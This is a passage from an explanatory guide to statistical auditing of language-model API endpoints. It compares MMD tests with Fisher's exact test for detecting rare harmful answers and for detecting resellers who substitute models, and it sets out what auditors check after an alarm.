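Liu and Gandy suggest choosing the margin θ by this power formula when no better standard exists. That is risky in an audit, because what counts as close enough then depends on the sample size. A regulator should instead set the margin based on the consequences of a change, then collect as many answers as that margin requires.

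The bootstrap test's error limit is also proved only for large samples. In Liu and Gandy's experiments, the test controlled its errors well with samples of a few hundred. A version based on a normal approximation had more power but declared equivalence too often when the true distance was close to a small margin.

### Rare harmful behavior

An audit of whole answers can miss a large change in a rare behavior. Suppose a model's harmful answers rise from 1% to 5% and its other answers stay as before. The distributions before and after the change still overlap almost completely. As with partial substitution, the squared MMD shrinks with the square of the share of answers affected. That share is 0.04 here, so the squared MMD is only 0.0016 times the squared MMD between ordinary and harmful answers.

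To compare this with chance variation, suppose ordinary answers fall into 20 equally common types and harmful answers form one more. With the exact-match kernel on these types and 200 answers per side, the biased estimate of the squared MMD averages 0.0095 if the model has not changed and 0.0112 if it has. The permutation threshold is about 0.015, so the test detects the change only 12% of the time.

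A direct test of the harmful rate does much better. Suppose the auditor finds 2 harmful answers among 200 in the reference sample and 10 among 200 in the current one. Fisher's exact test takes the 12 harmful answers as given and asks how often at least 10 of them would fall in the current sample if the labels were random:

p = Σₖ C(200, k) × C(200, 12 − k) / C(400, 12), for k = 10, 11 and 12

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The three terms are 0.0151, 0.0026 and 0.0002, so p is 0.018 and the test raises an alarm at level 0.05. This is a permutation test whose statistic is the number of harmful answers in the current sample, and it has the same finite-sample guarantee. With the same 400 answers, it has 69% power to detect a rise from 1% to 5%.

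| Test, 200 answers per side | Power against a rise from 1% to 5% |
|---|---|
| MMD on 21 types of answer | 12% |
| Fisher's exact test on harmful answers | 69% |

Fisher's test has more power because it ignores every other kind of change, including a fall in the harmful rate when the auditor tests only for a rise. The auditor has to name the behavior in advance, and whoever decides which answers are harmful should not know which sample each came from. An auditor who runs both tests must divide α between them.

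An audit this small cannot reliably detect very rare behavior. If neither sample of 200 contains a harmful answer, the current rate of harmful answers could still be as high as 1.5%, at 95% confidence. Using prompts that provoke the behavior more often can help, but the result then applies to those prompts and not to ordinary use.

Fang and colleagues' customer tool also tests a rate directly. It uses questions about obscure facts that the reference model answers consistently, whether right or wrong, and counts how often the reseller's answer differs. The tool first measures how often the reference model's own answers to the same question differ and takes a 99% upper confidence bound on that rate. It then uses an exact binomial test to check whether the reseller's mismatch rate exceeds the bound.

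The tool detected all 155 substitutions that could plausibly benefit a reseller. It raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself, but with so few comparisons, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 17%. In the field, it flagged 7 of 28 endpoints. An audit of GPT-6 Astra cost about $0.67. The binomial calculation assumes that mismatches on different questions are independent and equally likely.

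### What an alarm means

The alarm at the first of the five endpoints is evidence that its answers differ from those of the published weights. You can't tell from the p-value what caused the difference or whether the answers are worse. In the 2024 audit, one failing version of Llama 3.1 8B matched the 32-bit weights on coding tasks, while another solved almost none of them. The published weights themselves solved 39% of the tasks at 16-bit precision and 67% at 32-bit. Across pairs of endpoints and local copies, the MMD explained about 39% of the variation in the size of the accuracy gap. Gao and colleagues found that accuracy could differ in either direction.

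After an alarm, the auditor should first repeat the test with new answers from both sides. If the first alarm was due to chance, a second test at level 0.01 has at most a 1% chance of repeating it. But a repeat won't expose a mistake in the auditor's own setup, such as using the wrong prompt template, so the auditor should check the setup separately.

The next step is to find where the difference lies. The distance for each prompt shows whether the change is general or limited to, say, the Russian extracts. Reading the answers with the most extreme witness function scores may reveal a new greeting, truncated text or unusually repetitive wording.

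With the published weights, the auditor can also try to reproduce the change by lowering the temperature, compressing the model or adding a system prompt, then measuring which version's answers are closest to the endpoint's. Gao and colleagues used 100 answers per prompt to estimate these distances, ten times as many as in their tests. They estimated that Perplexity's Llama 3 8B was 0.03 from the original, about as far as GPT-3.5 Turbo. A close match suggests a cause but doesn't prove it, because different changes can produce similar answers.

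The auditor needs direct tests of accuracy, refusals or unsafe answers to determine whether the change is harmful, with enough answers to detect a difference that matters. Before publishing, the auditor should show the provider the evidence and give it a chance to explain, because it may have changed a default setting without realizing that the answers would be different. Until these checks support a stronger claim, the auditor can say that the endpoint's answers to these prompts differ from the reference, but not that the provider replaced the model.
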